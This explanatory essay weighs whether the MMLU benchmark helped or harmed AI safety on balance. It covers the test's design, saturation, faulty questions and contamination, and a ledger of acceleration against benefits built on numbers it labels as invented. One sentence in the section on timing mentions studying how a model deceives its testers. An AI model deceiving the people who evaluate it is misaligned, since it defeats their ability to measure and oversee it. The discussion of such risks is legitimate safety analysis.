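# Whether the MMLU benchmark was good or bad for AI safety on balance

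## MMLU and what a net effect on safety means

Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge for AI language models. Its 15,908 questions cover 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history, medicine and law. Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, released it with six co-authors in September 2020. Within a few years, MMLU scores were among those AI companies quoted most often when they announced new models. MMLU is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models.

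Hendrycks is also one of the better-known researchers who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and he now directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on that danger. His role raises the question of whether MMLU was good or bad for safety, which hardly comes up for most benchmarks. A famous test gives companies a target, which may help them build powerful AI sooner. If MMLU had that effect, people who fear powerful AI helped to speed up its development. But a test that clearly shows what models can do is also useful to people trying to keep them safe. Nobody appears to have measured the net effect directly. There is evidence about parts of it, but combining that evidence requires first explaining what MMLU is and what a net effect on safety means.

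### How the test works

MMLU was created because earlier tests quickly became too easy for language models. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the best models had passed human level on GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tasks, within a year, and on its harder replacement, SuperGLUE, in about the same time. Other recent tests covered the kind of common sense that almost every child has. Developers were training models on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, but no benchmark measured how much of the specialised material the models had learned. MMLU was meant to measure this by testing subjects that people have to study to learn.

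Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources. They took practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam, questions from undergraduate courses, and questions that Oxford University Press provides for readers of its books. Some fields appear at more than one level. Psychology, for example, has a high school section and a professional one. The test itself has 14,079 questions, with at least 100 for each subject. Another 1,540 are used to choose a model's settings, and five per subject serve as worked examples.

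Every question has four options. One from the high school mathematics section reads "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23, and the answer is 76. One of the harder questions, in professional medicine, describes a patient's blood results after thyroid surgery, and the examinee must work out which blood vessel the surgeon damaged.

The standard scoring method is "few-shot", which means that the prompt includes a few solved examples before the real question and the model gets no further training. The tester writes a prompt that names the subject, gives up to five questions with their answers, then adds the new question and ends with "Answer:". A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the tester compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D and counts the highest as the model's answer. The score is the percentage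 of correct answers. Hendrycks and colleagues picked multiple choice because free writing is hard to grade. They left out the large training set that came with most earlier benchmarks because they assumed that a model should already have learned the material from internet text. Both decisions made the test easy to run. Anyone with access to a language model could run it automatically and get a single number, which partly explains why so many people did.

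Guessing on MMLU gives a score of 25%. When the benchmark launched, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 43.9%, while the three smaller versions scored about the same as guessing. This gap is relevant to how much of the later progress came from size alone. The best score in the paper, 48.9%, came from UnifiedQA, a much smaller model that its developers had tuned on other question-and-answer collections. Untrained people hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, scored 34.5%, already below the largest GPT-3. But GPT-3's results were very uneven, with 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, and in some subjects its average confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points.

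The expert score of about 89.8% is less reliable than the other figures because no group of experts took the test. Hendrycks and colleagues used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile for those exams where they could find one (around 87% for the medical licensing exam), made what they called an educated guess for the rest, and averaged the results. The figure is therefore an estimate for a hypothetical panel with a top specialist in each subject. Later claims that a model had beaten human experts on MMLU rely on this estimate.

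Two remarks in the paper matter for judging its effect on safety. The first is the hope that the test would be "an enduring and informative goalpost". A goalpost is something to aim at, so the team can hardly have been surprised that MMLU became a target, meaning a score that developers try to raise and that therefore changes what they build. The second remark concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. GPT-3 did badly on professional law and on a section called Moral Scenarios. The paper describes high performance on such tasks as "crucial" for aligning future systems with human values, and says "future research should especially aim to increase accuracy on these tasks".

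That is a safety reason for wanting higher scores, but a weak one. In a typical Moral Scenarios item, the model has to say which of two short statements describes something clearly wrong. In one example, somebody falsely claims to have a stomach ache to leave work early, and somebody else locks the parents' gun safe while they sleep; the right answer is that only the lie is wrong. In The Markup's 2024 investigation *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*, the linguist Emily Bender, asked about such items, called it "a misapprehension" to conclude from right answers that a model has learned good values or is safe to use. Bender seems right. A model needs some grasp of ordinary morality to respect it, but one that labels lying as wrong may still lie. Besides, companies advertise the average over all 57 subjects, which a developer can raise just as well by improving on marketing or astronomy.

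### From headline score to retirement

Companies eagerly adopted MMLU as a target. In December 2023 Google's chief executive announced that a version of its Gemini model had scored 90.0% and was "the first model to outperform human experts" on the test. Soon afterwards, as The Markup also recorded, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta's newest Llama model was "already around 82 MMLU". By January 2026 scores above 90% were common, and the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, gave them as the reason for a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, because they were "limiting informed measurement" of the best models. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a more difficult successor by another group, had reached 90.1% when the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped it, according to *Independent AI testing authority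 turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. By the autumn of 2026 at least two of the leading companies had dropped the original test from their main results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, from September, does not list MMLU in its long tables of scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated the same month, reports only a translated descendant, Global MMLU, on which the model averaged 94.0% across 42 languages.

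This end state is usually called saturation, meaning that leading models score so near the ceiling that a test no longer separates them. Saturation is common. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group of researchers who study AI testing, reported high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks taken from major developers' technical reports. The figure appears in slides that accompany *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a systematic study by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026).

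MMLU's ceiling is below 100% because some of its questions are faulty. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts re-examine 100 questions from each subject, 5,700 in all. The experts looked for unclear questions, garbled options, questions with no right option or several, and mistakes in the answer key. They found faults in more than 9% of these questions, which gives an estimate of 6.49% for the whole test after adjusting for the different sizes of the subjects. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the questions. One virology answer marked correct recommended sending the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

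A model that knew everything, and disagreed with the answer key on every faulty question, would therefore score about 93.5%. The true ceiling is probably somewhat higher, since a question can be badly worded and still have a guessable answer. Scores in the low nineties leave very little room for improvement, and small gaps between models in that range are almost no evidence of which one knows more. Faulty questions can also change rankings at lower scores. When Gema and colleagues removed the bad virology questions, one version of Llama 3.1 went from sixteenth place to a tie for first. In law and formal logic, they found that models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. A model can easily match a wrong answer key if the key was in its training data, which researchers call contamination, but it is hard to do so by knowing the subject. Gema and colleagues treat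 the result as possible evidence of contamination.

MMLU was an enduring goalpost by the standards of the field. GLUE lasted about a year, while MMLU scores took more than three years after its launch to match the expert estimate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that tests which their makers expect to stay hard for years now saturate within months. MMLU's long life had mixed effects on safety, because it gave safety researchers more years of comparable measurements and gave developers more years with a target to work toward.

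### What counts as an effect

The net effect of MMLU on safety is the difference in AI risk between the world with MMLU and the most likely world without it, counting every way the test affected that risk. Risk can be defined in many ways, but the simplest for calculation is the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, in percentage points. The net effect is positive if MMLU lowered that probability.

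The "most likely world without it" is the one in which Hendrycks and colleagues never published MMLU. That world would still have had benchmarks. GLUE and SuperGLUE already existed in 2020, companies already liked to advertise scores, and somebody else would have written a hard test of knowledge sooner or later. People easily compare MMLU with a world that has no benchmarks at all, which exaggerates its effects. If a near copy had appeared six months later, most of MMLU's influence on developers would have happened anyway, and so would most of its usefulness to safety researchers. A good substitute therefore reduces both the benefits and the harms of publishing MMLU, though not obviously in proportion, because part of the benefit may depend on who wrote the test.

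Acceleration is the amount of time by which a contribution brings more capable AI forward. For catastrophic risk, the acceleration that matters is how much sooner dangerous systems arrive, which can be much smaller or larger than the shift in any particular product. Suppose the wish to look good on MMLU led a company to finish a model a month early in 2023. If the company's next model had to wait for a shipment of chips that arrived on the same date regardless, dangerous systems would come no sooner. If the early model brought in money that paid for more chips, they might come a month sooner or even more.

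It also helps to separate the sign of the effect (whether MMLU made the world safer or less safe) from its size. Arguments of this kind are mostly about sign, but an effect in either direction can be too small to deserve much credit or regret, and a researcher choosing the next project needs to know the size too. Even a tiny change in risk can matter if the potential harm is large enough. If a catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, changing its probability by one thousandth of a percentage point would change the expected number of deaths by about 80,000.

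Whether MMLU turned out well for safety is a separate question from whether it was reasonable to publish it. In September 2020 the best models got fewer than half the questions right, the standard tests had become too easy, and there was more to learn about what models knew and how overconfident they were. The paper's acknowledgements thank Jan Leike and David Krueger, who both work on AI safety, for comments, and Hendrycks held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk. People concerned with safety were therefore close to the project, though this doesn't show that anyone estimated how much it might speed up the field. Publishing could have been a reasonable decision given what was known in 2020 and still have harmed safety on balance, or an unreasonable one that helped. Hindsight is fair in judging the net effect, but praise and blame have to rest on what the researchers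 could have foreseen. They did at least foresee that people would try to improve models' scores on the test, since they invited it.

### The ledger and a break-even example

With these definitions the net effect can take the form of a short ledger:

*Net effect = safety value of information + value as a research tool + value of the authors' standing − (days of acceleration × harm per day)*

The safety value of information is the reduction in risk that comes from people knowing earlier or more exactly how capable AI models are. Forecasters, regulators and researchers deciding what to work on could act on that knowledge. The value as a research tool is what safety researchers gain from using the test in their own experiments, for example to check that a method which makes a model refuse dangerous requests has not also made it less capable. Standing means the reputation and access that Hendrycks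 and the other authors gained from MMLU's success, and its value is whatever reduction in risk they achieved with it. The last entry is the acceleration, in days, multiplied by the risk that each day adds.

Each entry is a difference from the counterfactual, so the research tool counts only for what it offered beyond the next best test. Any entry can be negative. Standing would be negative if its holders used it in ways that made things worse. Harm per day would be negative if arriving sooner were safer, as some people in the field believe, and then the acceleration would count in MMLU's favour. A single event can also belong in two places. When Google announced its 90.0%, regulators learned something about the state of AI and Google's rivals learned what they had to beat.

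Suppose, using invented numbers, that MMLU brought dangerous AI forward by 7 days and that each day added 0.001 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. The added risk is then 7 × 0.001 = 0.007 percentage points, or about one chance in 14,000. For MMLU to break even, the three benefits together have to lower the probability of catastrophe by the same amount. If the harm simply adds up, this daily figure implies that a full year of acceleration would raise the risk by 0.365 percentage points. Someone who thinks a year would raise it by a full percentage point would use about 0.0027 points per day instead.

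The benefits also need invented values, say 0.003 points for information, 0.003 for the research tool and 0.002 for standing, for a total of 0.008. At the 0.001 points of harm per day assumed above, MMLU comes out ahead by 0.001 points at 7 days, breaks even at 8 days, and is behind by 0.002 points at 10 days. With these values, three extra days in a history of several years would change the benchmark's net effect from good to bad.

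The table keeps the benefits fixed at 0.008 percentage points and varies only the acceleration and the harm per day. Each cell shows the total harm in percentage points, and MMLU is harmful on balance wherever that number is greater than 0.008.

| Harm per day (invented) | 1 day sooner | 7 days sooner | 30 days sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 points | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.003 |
| 0.001 points | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.03 |
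| 0.01 points | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.3 |

MMLU is good for safety on balance in five of the nine cells and bad in four. The largest estimated harm is 3,000 times the smallest because each estimate multiplies two quantities, which also multiplies their errors. If the value of the research tool were underestimated by a factor of ten, correcting it would add 0.027 points to the benefits. That would matter, but it would change the net effect far less than moving between the corners of the table.

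The benefits are hard to put in percentage points, but one can count the safety papers that used MMLU, look at forecasts that relied on it, and follow what its authors did later. There is less evidence about acceleration, because no one can observe a world in which developers never had the test. The best one can do is study how much developers adapted their training to it and how much they would have improved anyway. The harm from each day of acceleration is even harder to estimate. No fact about MMLU helps, because the harm depends on how dangerous AI will be and what people would do with extra time. Two people could agree that the test sped up AI development by 7 days and reduced risk by 0.008 percentage points through its benefits, yet disagree about its net effect. If one puts the harm at 0.0001 points per day and the other at 0.01, the first would conclude that MMLU lowered the risk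 by 0.0073 points and the second that it raised it by 0.062.

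## Judgments of MMLU and of similar tests built by safety researchers

Nobody seems to have published a judgment on whether MMLU was good or bad for safety overall. Hendrycks has explained what he wanted the test to do and which other tests he would not want developers to try to score well on, but he does not appear to have said whether MMLU did more good than harm. People who worry about AI risk have argued at length over whether they should build tests of AI ability. Most of that argument is about benchmarks in general or newer ones, so it applies to MMLU only as far as MMLU resembles them.

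### What Hendrycks wanted from the test

In April 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose reported, in *A.I. Has a Measurement Problem*, Hendrycks's explanation that he built the test because the pace of AI progress alarmed him and he wanted other researchers to take it more seriously, and never for bragging rights.

On this account, MMLU was a kind of warning. But the account is a recollection from almost four years later, and the 2020 paper openly invited researchers to raise their models' scores. The two aims are compatible, since someone can want colleagues to compete on a test and still dislike seeing the results in advertisements. Whether developers chase a score for science or for publicity makes little difference to acceleration.

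Hendrycks gave a longer history in a September 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*. He had been building a test of ethical understanding, but models were picking up common sense and starting to do well on the test. He looked for harder moral material in tort law and criminal law and collected perhaps 2,000 legal questions. Then he decided to add almost any exam that people set for one another, which gave MMLU the breadth that made it famous, and the team spent about a month copying questions. MMLU's origin in work on machine ethics helps to explain why a paper about exam questions has a passage on aligning AI with human values.

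Hendrycks recalls that the first objections came from researchers in natural language processing, who feared that the test would reward models for memorising the internet instead of learning English better. They weren't worried about catastrophe, but they did assume that a benchmark changes what developers build. Hendrycks thought that academics punished anyone who made strong claims for AI, a habit left over from earlier decades when the field had promised too much and lost its funding. He believes this is one reason ChatGPT took the world by surprise. If he is right, MMLU was a useful correction because it showed plainly how much models knew.

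He also predicted in the interview that a model trained with about ten times more computation might pass 90% on MMLU. After that, he said, the test would "cease to be a guide for frontier development", although researchers working on efficiency could still use it to try to reach a given score with less computation. This implies that MMLU had been a guide until then, and Hendrycks may have meant that it helped outsiders follow what the leading companies were doing or that it helped the companies decide what to do next. His remark about efficiency is clearly about developers, though, and a developer who gets the same score with less computation has made capable AI cheaper.

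MMLU's results showed that models were weak in science and mathematics, so Hendrycks and his colleagues compiled MATH, a set of about 12,500 competition problems. By 2024 he was attributing the past year's gains on MATH to training data that developers had generated to raise scores on it.

The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, asked Hendrycks what responsibility the maker of a benchmark has for its effects on the field. Hendrycks answered that hill climbing is unwelcome on some tests. (Hill climbing means repeatedly changing a model or its training and keeping the changes that raise a chosen score.) His example was a planned test on creating and manipulating viruses, which would show a model a photograph of a virology student's laboratory, state a goal and ask for the next step. A model that scored high could help somebody make a weapon, so he wanted scores to stay low. He had a similar worry about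 scoring AI agents on how much money they make online, because the easiest way to earn it might be to cheat people.

In both examples, the tested skill is itself dangerous. MMLU easily passes by that standard because its questions come from ordinary exams and study material. But Hendrycks's answer doesn't address the more general worry that a test of harmless knowledge can speed up the development of AI that is good at everything, including making weapons. He added that people had thought little about the ethics of benchmarks because chatbots were only somewhat better than a search engine and could do little harm. That is a fair excuse only if the harm comes from the models people were testing at the time rather than from their successors.

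His main argument for hard tests was that controlling the pace of AI progress would require them. If the world wanted to limit AI to a threefold improvement each year instead of a hundredfold one, somebody would have to measure the improvement. Once models are smarter than people, measuring it will take questions too hard for people to answer. MMLU stops at the level of a human specialist, so it could have supported such a limit only in the early years.

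### The standard of 2022

Hendrycks always thought that benchmarks influence research. *Devising ML Metrics*, a Center for AI Safety guide that he drafted in 2022 with Thomas Woodside, the Center's first employee, opens with the sentence "Metrics drive the ML field" ("ML" is machine learning). The guide explains how to make a benchmark that people will use. The benchmark should report a single number, even if its parts differ in kind, because researchers do not want to quote eight. It should have a clear floor and ceiling, start with low scores and need no human graders. It should also have a few thousand questions, so that it can detect an improvement of one percentage point.

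MMLU has all these features. On its 14,079 test questions, a score near 50% has a standard error (the typical error due to chance in the choice of questions) of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 14,079), or about 0.4 percentage points. With 500 questions it would be about 2.2 points, and two models would have to differ by several points before anyone could be confident which was better. This precision is useful to a regulator comparing models, and at least as useful to a developer deciding which small changes to keep.

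In the same year, Hendrycks helped write a standard for safety research that MMLU seems to fit poorly. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) warned that safety work can make AI more capable in general, a side effect it called a capabilities externality. Its main example is anomaly detection, the ability to notice when an input is unlike anything a model has seen before. Image models that are more accurate in general also tend to be better at this, so a researcher can improve the safety score just by building a better image model, which the field would have done anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted safety researchers to measure both safety and general ability, and to look for methods that improve the safety score without much changing general ability. The more cautious version of their advice is to avoid capabilities externalities altogether.

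Hendrycks has kept to this idea. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, examines how closely safety benchmarks track general capabilities and gives "general knowledge and reasoning" as examples of those capabilities. MMLU tests very nearly the same things.

Hendrycks and Mazeika supplied a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own work. Six of its questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities, and for MMLU the answers would look something like this:

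| Question, in short | Likely answer for MMLU |
|---|---|
| How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | It tells people how capable models are, but makes no model safer |
| How might it hasten general capabilities? | It gives developers a target and a way to compare experiments |
| Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers already work on? | Yes, question answering |
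| Does it help research toward general goals, such as reasoning? | Yes |
| In people, does general ability or education predict the skill? | Yes, the questions are mostly exam questions |
| Does it advance safety by way of other capabilities? | Partly, since the 2020 paper wanted better scores on law for the sake of alignment |

The questionnaire comes with a warning that single answers do not settle the matter, but MMLU gets an unfavourable answer to nearly every question. The worked examples show that even small effects are supposed to be reported. The sheet for Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally, mentions that the team had modified a software library to make an old language model run faster. By that standard, a test that the whole industry adopted certainly deserves a mention.

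There are some reasons to judge MMLU less harshly. It came out two years before the standard, though this is a limited defence for Hendrycks. In the podcast he described his first week of research, in 2016, as capabilities work and everything since then, which includes MMLU, as safety work. A better defence is that the standard itself requires tests like MMLU, because researchers need a measure of general ability to show that a safety method leaves it unchanged. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and scores in Atari video games. Neither is much help with a language model, so language models needed an equivalent. Judging MMLU harshly could also mean condemning public warnings about AI, which draw attention to it and perhaps investment. Hendrycks argued in 2022 that this is no reason to keep quiet.

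Even so, MMLU does not meet the standard as written. It improved the measurement of general ability, and any benefit to safety came indirectly, through how people used the measurements. But failing a precautionary rule does not show that MMLU did harm on balance. The rule exists because the effects of capability on safety are hard to predict, and following it spares researchers from having to estimate them.

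### A survey about measuring capabilities

The closest thing to a vote among experts took place in 2023. Ajeya Cotra, a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, wanted to fund benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, as well as studies and forecasts of what language models could do in the real world. She expected this work to bring superhuman AI sooner, but she thought the benefits outweighed that. The work could convince people that powerful AI was close, if it was, and would let governments and companies tie precautions to measured capabilities.

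Before going ahead, Cotra sent a survey to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on AI risk for several years. She was worried about the unilateralist's curse. If many people can each take some step alone, the one who takes it tends to be the person who most overrates it, so it makes sense to ask the others first.

Thirty people replied. Setting aside other uses of the money, 11 thought the plan was positive and 14 leaned positive. Four had no idea, one leaned negative and nobody chose plain "negative". Reactions were more mixed when Cotra asked for a first instinct, before much thought or deference to others, with 16 people liking the plan and 11 feeling torn.

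Even if all 17 people who did not answer had been opposed, 25 of the 47, or 53%, would still have been in favour. The survey's other weaknesses are harder to quantify. Cotra chose whom to ask, and told them that she wanted to launch the programme and why she thought it was good. She also had a lot of influence over grants in a field where many people depend on them, and the survey was not anonymous. Some respondents may have leaned positive because that was easier than telling a major funder that her plan was dangerous. One critic said at the time that an independent party should have run the survey.

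Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, was among those who answered "no idea". He thought that seeing what models can do was probably necessary, but that there was a good chance tests would miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security. Even accurate tests might not help, because he knew of no workable plan for what to do once they showed that models had dangerous abilities. In the ledger's terms, he doubted that information has much safety value, because it lowers risk only if somebody acts on it.

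Jonathan Uesato, an AI researcher, was confident about the plan but more confident about tests for specific dangerous abilities, which he thought were less likely to advance AI in general. Oliver Habryka leaned positive but said his view depended on how the grantees would spend the money. A $5 million training run to make a leading model better at a large variety of games seemed bad to him, but he thought smaller experiments costing under $1 million were probably fine.

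The result gives MMLU modest support at best. It shows that in 2023 most of a well-informed group thought measuring AI was worth some acceleration. But the group was judging tests of what AI agents can do, which are better evidence of danger than an exam in marketing or astronomy. Uesato's distinction also counts against MMLU, which is about as general as a test can be. On the other hand, a benchmark for agents helps developers build systems that act on their own, which may well be worse to speed up than knowledge of exam subjects.

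### Who gains more from a public test

On internet forums about AI risk, critics of capability benchmarks argue more bluntly that developers use these tests to improve AI. Researchers try an idea and keep it if the score goes up, and the field has worked this way for over a decade. The critics conclude that anyone who publishes a good general test is doing part of the developers' job.

The usual reply is that developers already have plenty of their own tests, which outsiders never see, so a company learns little from one more public benchmark, while everyone else learns a lot. A law that restricts powerful AI also needs some way to define "powerful". A politician who doubts that AI will become powerful may still agree to a rule that takes effect only if some future model passes a test.

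How well this reply fits MMLU depends on the year. Hard, broad public tests were scarce in 2020 and seem to have stayed scarce for a while. Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, recalled on The Cognitive Revolution that the model easily beat every other benchmark but still got questions wrong on MMLU. For a time, then, people could learn things from MMLU that they could not learn from other tests, and there is no reason to think that only the public did so.

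The public may also have learned less than the reply assumes. When Roose looked into AI testing in 2024, he found users, regulators and even developers "grasping in the dark". Companies administered MMLU in slightly different ways, so their scores were not always comparable, and no independent body checked them. Still, the public might have known even less without MMLU. Roose also quoted an investor, Nathan Benaich, who said that most developers really judge their models on instinct. If Benaich is right, the critics overrate how much any benchmark steers development, and MMLU's harm and benefit were both smaller than they seem.

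Some of the disagreement is about how a model changes when developers try to raise its score. One forum commenter described the possibilities using a quantum physics test as an example. Training on the subject might make a model smarter in general, or it might just fill the model with physics trivia. Even then, researchers could use the test to learn which training methods work, which could speed up progress. But if the questions are public and models memorise the answers, the scores become useless even for that.

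This matters for MMLU because its harms and benefits both depend partly on whether its scores reflected real ability. If they did, they helped developers choose better methods and gave the public an accurate picture of what models could do. If developers mostly raised scores by training models on exam facts or leaked answers, they did not bring dangerous AI much closer, but anyone who relied on the scores was misled. A critic who says that MMLU sped up AI and also gave the public no useful information has to explain why it was informative only to developers.

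Another weakness of the information argument is that a test that convinces doubters that AI is improving quickly may convince investors too. Hendrycks wanted MMLU to make researchers take the progress seriously, but he could not control which of them would be alarmed and which would be inspired to build larger models.

Hendrycks objected to hill climbing on tests of dangerous skills but seemed content with it on general tests. Several commenters in the forum debate worried more about general tests, because an AI company has little to gain from a model that is good at making weapons but much to gain from a higher general score. Even a defender of benchmarks conceded that Humanity's Last Exam, the successor to MMLU that Hendrycks helped to create, was worse in this respect. Both views can be right, because an extra point on a virology test does more damage, but an extra point on MMLU is much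 more likely.

One of the harshest critics expected that if safety researchers refused to write a benchmark, somebody else would write it. He advised them to leave the job to people who work on capabilities and to spend their time on alignment. But if the benchmark would be written anyway, safety researchers cause little acceleration by writing it, and the remaining objection is that they wasted effort. That objection is weak for MMLU, because collecting the questions took about a month and it became one of the most widely used tests in the field.

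### Whether arriving sooner is worse

Most of these arguments assume that developing powerful AI sooner makes the world less safe. Cotra thought so because people are not ready for it. Habryka agreed that slowing down is good, and was unimpressed by the argument that humanity can handle superhuman AI better now than it could later. Hendrycks and Mazeika described the effect of greater intelligence on safety as "mixed", because a more intelligent model can avoid mistakes and help people make wiser decisions, but can also do more damage or serve a malicious user.

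That point is about how capable AI is, but MMLU at most changed when a given level of capability arrives. If the same systems are coming either way, MMLU's effect on safety depends on how people would have used the extra time.

Some preparation for dangerous AI systems takes time regardless of how fast the technology advances. Students need years to become researchers, and laws and treaties take time to negotiate. Other preparation has to wait for the technology, since nobody can study how a model deceives its testers until a model is capable of it. Suppose MMLU brought every later model forward by 7 days. Lawmakers would have 7 fewer days before dangerous systems arrive. Researchers who study models would lose almost nothing, because they would have the same amount of time between the arrival of the models they need and the arrival of the dangerous ones.

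In the ledger's invented example, MMLU's harm equals its benefit at 8 days of acceleration. If only half the value of a day's preparation depends on calendar time, each day of acceleration does half as much harm, so the break-even point is 16 days.

The timing of the speed-up matters for the same reason. Losing a day does the most harm just before dangerous systems arrive, when the most people are working on the most relevant models. MMLU was most useful for telling leading models apart in its first few years. By September 2024, Hendrycks said, scores had been stuck in the high eighties since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The test's direct influence on developers therefore probably came mostly when a lost day did less harm. Some of an early gain may also disappear later. Chips get cheaper whether or not researchers are making progress, so a field that starts late can catch up faster,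 and a week gained in 2021 could shrink to a day or two by the time dangerous systems arrive. An early gain could also grow, if early success brought in more money.

People who want faster progress sometimes say that safety researchers need more capable models to study. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that existing models leave plenty of neglected problems to work on, and that the rest of the field will build better models without safety researchers' help. This is a good answer to a safety researcher who proposes to build a stronger model, but it does not show that a small, early speed-up does much harm.

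The assumption that sooner is worse therefore looks right for anyone who expects a serious chance of catastrophe, because at least some preparation depends on calendar time and nothing about MMLU makes up for the time lost. But a day of acceleration in 2021 probably did less harm than a day of acceleration would do now, so using a single figure for both will overstate the case against the test.

Counting how many days sooner dangerous AI might arrive also leaves out a possible harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika name competition as one of the pressures that lead teams to cut corners on safety or ignore troubling signs. When every company reports a score on the same test, each company and its investors can see how far behind it is. A company that shortens its safety checks to announce a higher score before a rival does may not bring dangerous AI any closer, but it gets into the habit of releasing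 models it has not properly examined. No one has measured how often MMLU had this effect, if it ever did. Any such harm would have to be counted separately, because it would remain even if AI's earlier arrival turned out to be harmless.

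## Whether developers trained models toward MMLU

A higher MMLU score counts as acceleration only if the model behind it can do more. A public test can change the models that developers build in at least four ways, and these add very different amounts of real ability:

- Developers can train a model on the test's own questions and answers, deliberately or by accident. This is contamination. It raises the score and teaches the model about as much as a stolen answer key teaches a student.
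- They can train it on material that resembles the test's format or subject matter, without using the actual questions. Researchers call this training on the test task. Practice with the format mostly raises the score, while study of the subjects can add real knowledge.
- They can hill-climb with training data or methods, keeping whichever gives the best score. This adds real ability if the winner is also better at things the test leaves out.
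- They can compete for the headline number. Competition teaches a model nothing by itself, but it can lead a company to spend more or finish sooner, and it is a motive for everything else on this list.

### Practice and study in the 2020 experiments

UnifiedQA, which beat the largest GPT-3 by five points when MMLU came out, had 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as that GPT-3. Its developers had fine-tuned an existing model called T5 on other collections of questions, but not on MMLU itself. (Fine-tuning is a fairly short round of extra training after pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns to predict text.) A version with 3 billion parameters scored 43.7%, about the same as the largest GPT-3, and one with 60 million scored 29.3%, while a GPT-3 with 13 billion scored 26.0%. In 2020, developers could therefore get a good MMLU score much more cheaply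 by fine-tuning a model on questions than by building a huge one.

Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions was not enough without extensive pretraining, though. Hendrycks and colleagues also fine-tuned three smaller models on UnifiedQA's multiple-choice questions and on MMLU questions held out from the main test. These models scored between 27.1% and 32.4%. The best was GPT-2, which had half as many parameters as the version of UnifiedQA that scored 43.7%, and the team attributed the difference to the larger amount of text in T5's pretraining. UnifiedQA's score also fell by several points when the team left out a marker at the end of the input. A model's knowledge of medicine can't depend on that marker, so the score must partly reflect how well the model handles the format.

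The team then tried to teach law to RoBERTa, a small model with 125 million parameters. After they fine-tuned it on about 2,000 extra law questions, it scored 32.8% on professional law, where guessing gives 25%. When they first trained it on about 1.6 million summaries of court cases and then fine-tuned it the same way, it scored 36.1%, a gain of 3.3 points. RoBERTa was so small that the result is weak evidence of how much GPT-3 would have gained from the same material.

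Hendrycks and colleagues used the example of law to argue that future models would have to learn more during pretraining. Fewer than 5,000 practice questions exist for the American bar exam, and nobody could learn all of the law from those. Developers who took this advice would make their models more knowledgeable, which is a real gain in ability.

### How much of the later progress was practice

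The best evidence on what developers did comes from *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025). They tested 56 base models (models straight out of pretraining) with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Around that date, developers' technical reports began to mention practices that could amount to training on the test task. The teams behind Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instructions with example answers in the pretraining data. Stability AI rewrote some of its data to look more like questions and answers. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 by training trial models and comparing their benchmark scores.

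A fair comparison has to allow for computation, since a model that has had more of it usually scores higher. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated each model's pretraining computation as 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, comes to 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The much smaller Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, comes to 7.2 × 10²³, so the two should be about equally good, and on these tests they are. The researchers then fitted the following formula to all the scores:

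*A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r*

*A* is a model's accuracy and *C* is its computation. Below the threshold *c*, a model only guesses and scores *r* (0.25 on MMLU), and above it accuracy rises at the rate *α*. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the lead that newer models have at equal computation. This lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

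The researchers then gave every model the same practice on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and repeated the test. The newer models' lead on MMLU fell from 7.3 points to −0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The practice settings might have happened to suit the older models, so the researchers also searched for the best settings for each newer model while keeping the older models' settings unchanged. Even with this advantage, the newer models led by only 0.5 points, which was not significant either.

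Most of the change came from older models catching up. Some that had scored no better than chance gained more than ten points, while the newer models improved little. Each model trained three times on about 30 million tokens of practice material. The total of about 90 million tokens is less than 0.01% of the trillion that Meta used to pretrain its first 7-billion-parameter Llama. So little text can't have taught the older models 57 subjects. They must already have encoded many of the answers but been unable to produce them in this format.

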